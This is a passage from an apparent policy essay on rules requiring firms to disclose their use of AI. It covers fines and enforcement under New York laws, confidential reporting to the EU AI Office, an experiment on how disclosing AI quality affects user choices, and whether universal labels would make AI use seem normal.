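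New York's fine for an unlabelled synthetic performer is $1,000 for a first violation, which would raise the average cost of hiding from $3,000 to $3,100. The $5,000 fine for later violations would raise it to $3,500. The fine alone would rarely persuade a company to label its AI use if it expected a serious backlash. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* says the law doesn't expressly let private individuals sue, so enforcement probably rests with the state. The law may still have an effect, because many companies follow rules without calculating the odds and their lawyers may insist on a label.

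Local Law 144 has the opposite weakness. Its fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for one violation that lasts a year. If the chance of being caught that year were one in 1,000, the expected fine would be about $550.

Higher fines also give firms more reason to spend money on avoiding detection, as Friehe and Miceli's model predicts. It costs less to avoid learning whether AI was used. New York's advertising law applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" that an ad contains a synthetic performer. An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate also counted the knowledge of an agent or employee, but the final version does not mention it. A court might still treat what an employee knows as known to the company. Even so, an advertiser has less reason to ask its production studio how it made a film. Requiring advertisers to ask their suppliers and keep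 the answers would remove the advantage of not knowing.

The evidence that penalties reduce hiding is also thin. Companies hid fewer cyber-attacks in states that required reporting, but the difference could be due to chance. No one knows how many Kickstarter creators hide their AI use despite the threat of suspension.

A penalty for lying can work even where silence is legal. When the AI Office sends a firm a simple request for information, the firm may ignore it but can be fined for a misleading answer. The firm is then like Grossman's apple seller, who can say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If the firm says nothing, the office can draw its own conclusion and then order the firm to answer.

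### Telling an authority but not the customers

Confidential reporting makes it less risky for firms to admit using AI, but adds no penalty for hiding that use. The greeting-card publisher loses no customers by telling a statistician about its image generator if the statistician publishes only totals. The best evidence that confidentiality increases reporting is the rise in near-miss reports from Danish air traffic controllers. But Denmark both protected controllers who reported and required them to report, so confidentiality may not have been enough by itself.

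Firms must also believe the promise. The EU's AI Office may use what it collects in investigations only to enforce the AI Act, but it must publish its decisions on violations and name the firms. Publishers with clean records have little to fear from that, but one that has already broken a labelling rule would be giving the authority evidence against itself, unless the authority offered leniency to firms that came forward.

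Confidential reporting to an authority would miss AI use that staff hide from their managers, and it would miss firms that lie if the authority never checks their answers. Confidentiality also removes the public pressure that might have led a firm to stop using AI. The state would have a better count of publishers using image generators, but customers who wanted hand-drawn cards would know no more than before.

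### An experiment with AI of unknown quality

Customers can't tell from a bare "made with AI" label whether the AI was any good. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people learn more about the AI's quality. They asked 330 participants to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin image showed signs of cancer. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

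Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call lemons, only 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, but a third of the lemons also scored well. A final group also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which let them identify every lemon. The table shows how many more correct answers each kind of disclosure produced in ten decisions than names alone.

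| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Gain from scores alone | Gain from full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 | Not tested |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 | Not tested |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3, which could be chance | 3.0 |

The scores did not change how often people used AI, but people did better because they picked better systems. With nine lemons (low-quality systems), full information increased AI use, but participants still gave the AI only 58% of decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right nine times out of ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

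The experiment does not measure stigma, because every participant knew the systems were AI and no one was judging another person for using them. Participants who made a decision themselves may have done so because they trusted their own judgment. The experiment also does not show whether disclosure rules reduce hidden use, because the researchers controlled the systems and what participants could see, and no seller could lie, withdraw a product or improve it.

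It does suggest that information about quality can steer people away from bad AI without putting them off AI altogether. A yes-or-no label can't do that, because careful and careless users get the same label.

Erlei and colleagues also review disclosure in other markets. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in healthcare affected patients' choices but also gave providers a reason to select less risky patients. Unlike restaurant grades, most AI labels are not backed by an inspection.

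### Whether universal labels would make AI ordinary

Supporters of universal labels can argue that firms benefit from hiding AI use only while disclosure is unusual. If nearly every card in the shop carried an AI label, customers would stop noticing the labels, and a publisher would gain little by leaving one off. Critics reply that firms willing to break the rule will leave the label off anyway, so customers will punish only those that comply.

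The supporters' best evidence is that software code reviewers who work where AI is routine did not penalize people for disclosing its use. This fits Schilke and Reimann's view that people punish AI use because it departs from what they consider normal. But the reviewers may have accepted AI because it helped them, before anyone thought of disclosing it. Familiarity has not had the same effect on the public so far. Chatbot use in America has grown quickly since 2024, while overall concern about AI has barely changed and young adults have become more worried.

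The critics have stronger evidence about the near future. After Kickstarter made disclosure compulsory, AI-related projects lost a large share of their funding, and in Schilke and Reimann's experiments compulsory disclosure reduced trust as much as voluntary disclosure did. The losses on Kickstarter may be larger than a universal label would cause in other markets, because most projects there did not involve AI and backers could easily move their money. A customer who finds AI labels on 90 of 100 cards has fewer alternatives.

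As more firms comply, hiding AI use can also become more rewarding for those that still do it. Suppose 60 of 100 publishers use AI and the law requires all 60 to label their cards.

| Share of AI users that obey | Publishers with labels | Publishers hiding AI | Publishers without AI | Share of unlabelled publishers that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 48 | 40 | 55% |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 40 | 43% |
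| 90% | 54 | 6 | 40 | 13% |

A missing label means little when few publishers obey the law, but when most obey, customers have good reason to think that an unlabelled card is human work. The six publishers still hiding their AI use then benefit from that trust, and the law removes their advantage only if detection improves along with compliance.

Labels alone are therefore unlikely to make AI use seem normal, and a weakly enforced disclosure rule would probably hurt honest firms first. The supporters' argument is most plausible in trades where most competitors already use AI and an authority can check compliance. In a trade where AI is rare and disliked, a well-enforced labeling rule would be more likely to make firms stop using AI.

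### Asking how much AI a firm uses, or what it does

A rule could require firms to disclose how much of the work AI did, so a publisher that used a chatbot to check spelling wouldn't carry the same label as one that generated every card. Kickstarter backers cared a great deal about this difference, and clear, specific disclosures attracted more of them than vague ones. But readers of short stories marked down a person who wrote with AI almost as much as AI alone. A more precise label would therefore reduce the penalty for only some firms.

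The degree of AI use is also easy to dispute. Local Law 144's requirements depended on whether an employer gave software more weight than any other criterion, which only the employer could know. If a law required a label whenever AI did more than half the work, many firms would presumably report just under half, and workers who knew otherwise might stay quiet because they were hiding their own AI use.

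The EU's exception for reviewed text is more useful because it rewards editorial checking. A newspaper can avoid the label by having an editor check the substance of an article, which matters because the American audit found many errors in AI-generated articles. Readers get a more accurate article if the editor checks it properly, even though they never learn that AI drafted it. But an editor could just skim the article and the newspaper could still hide its AI use, so an authority would need to see records of the review.

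Rules can also require employers to report outcomes. Local Law 144 does this for employers that admit they are covered, through an audit that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The city could instead require every large employer to publish those selection rates, whether software or a person chose the candidates. Employers would then gain nothing by denying that they used AI, and applicants could also learn about bias among human recruiters. New York's proposed annual reports on jobs lost and created because of AI are a weaker version, since employers would still have to decide which changes AI had caused.

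Measuring consequences takes more work than printing a label, and firms can manipulate the results, as healthcare providers did by avoiding risky patients. Measurement also would not satisfy a customer who objects to AI however well it performs. She wants to know whether a person drew the card, and she can learn that only from a label about how the publisher made it.
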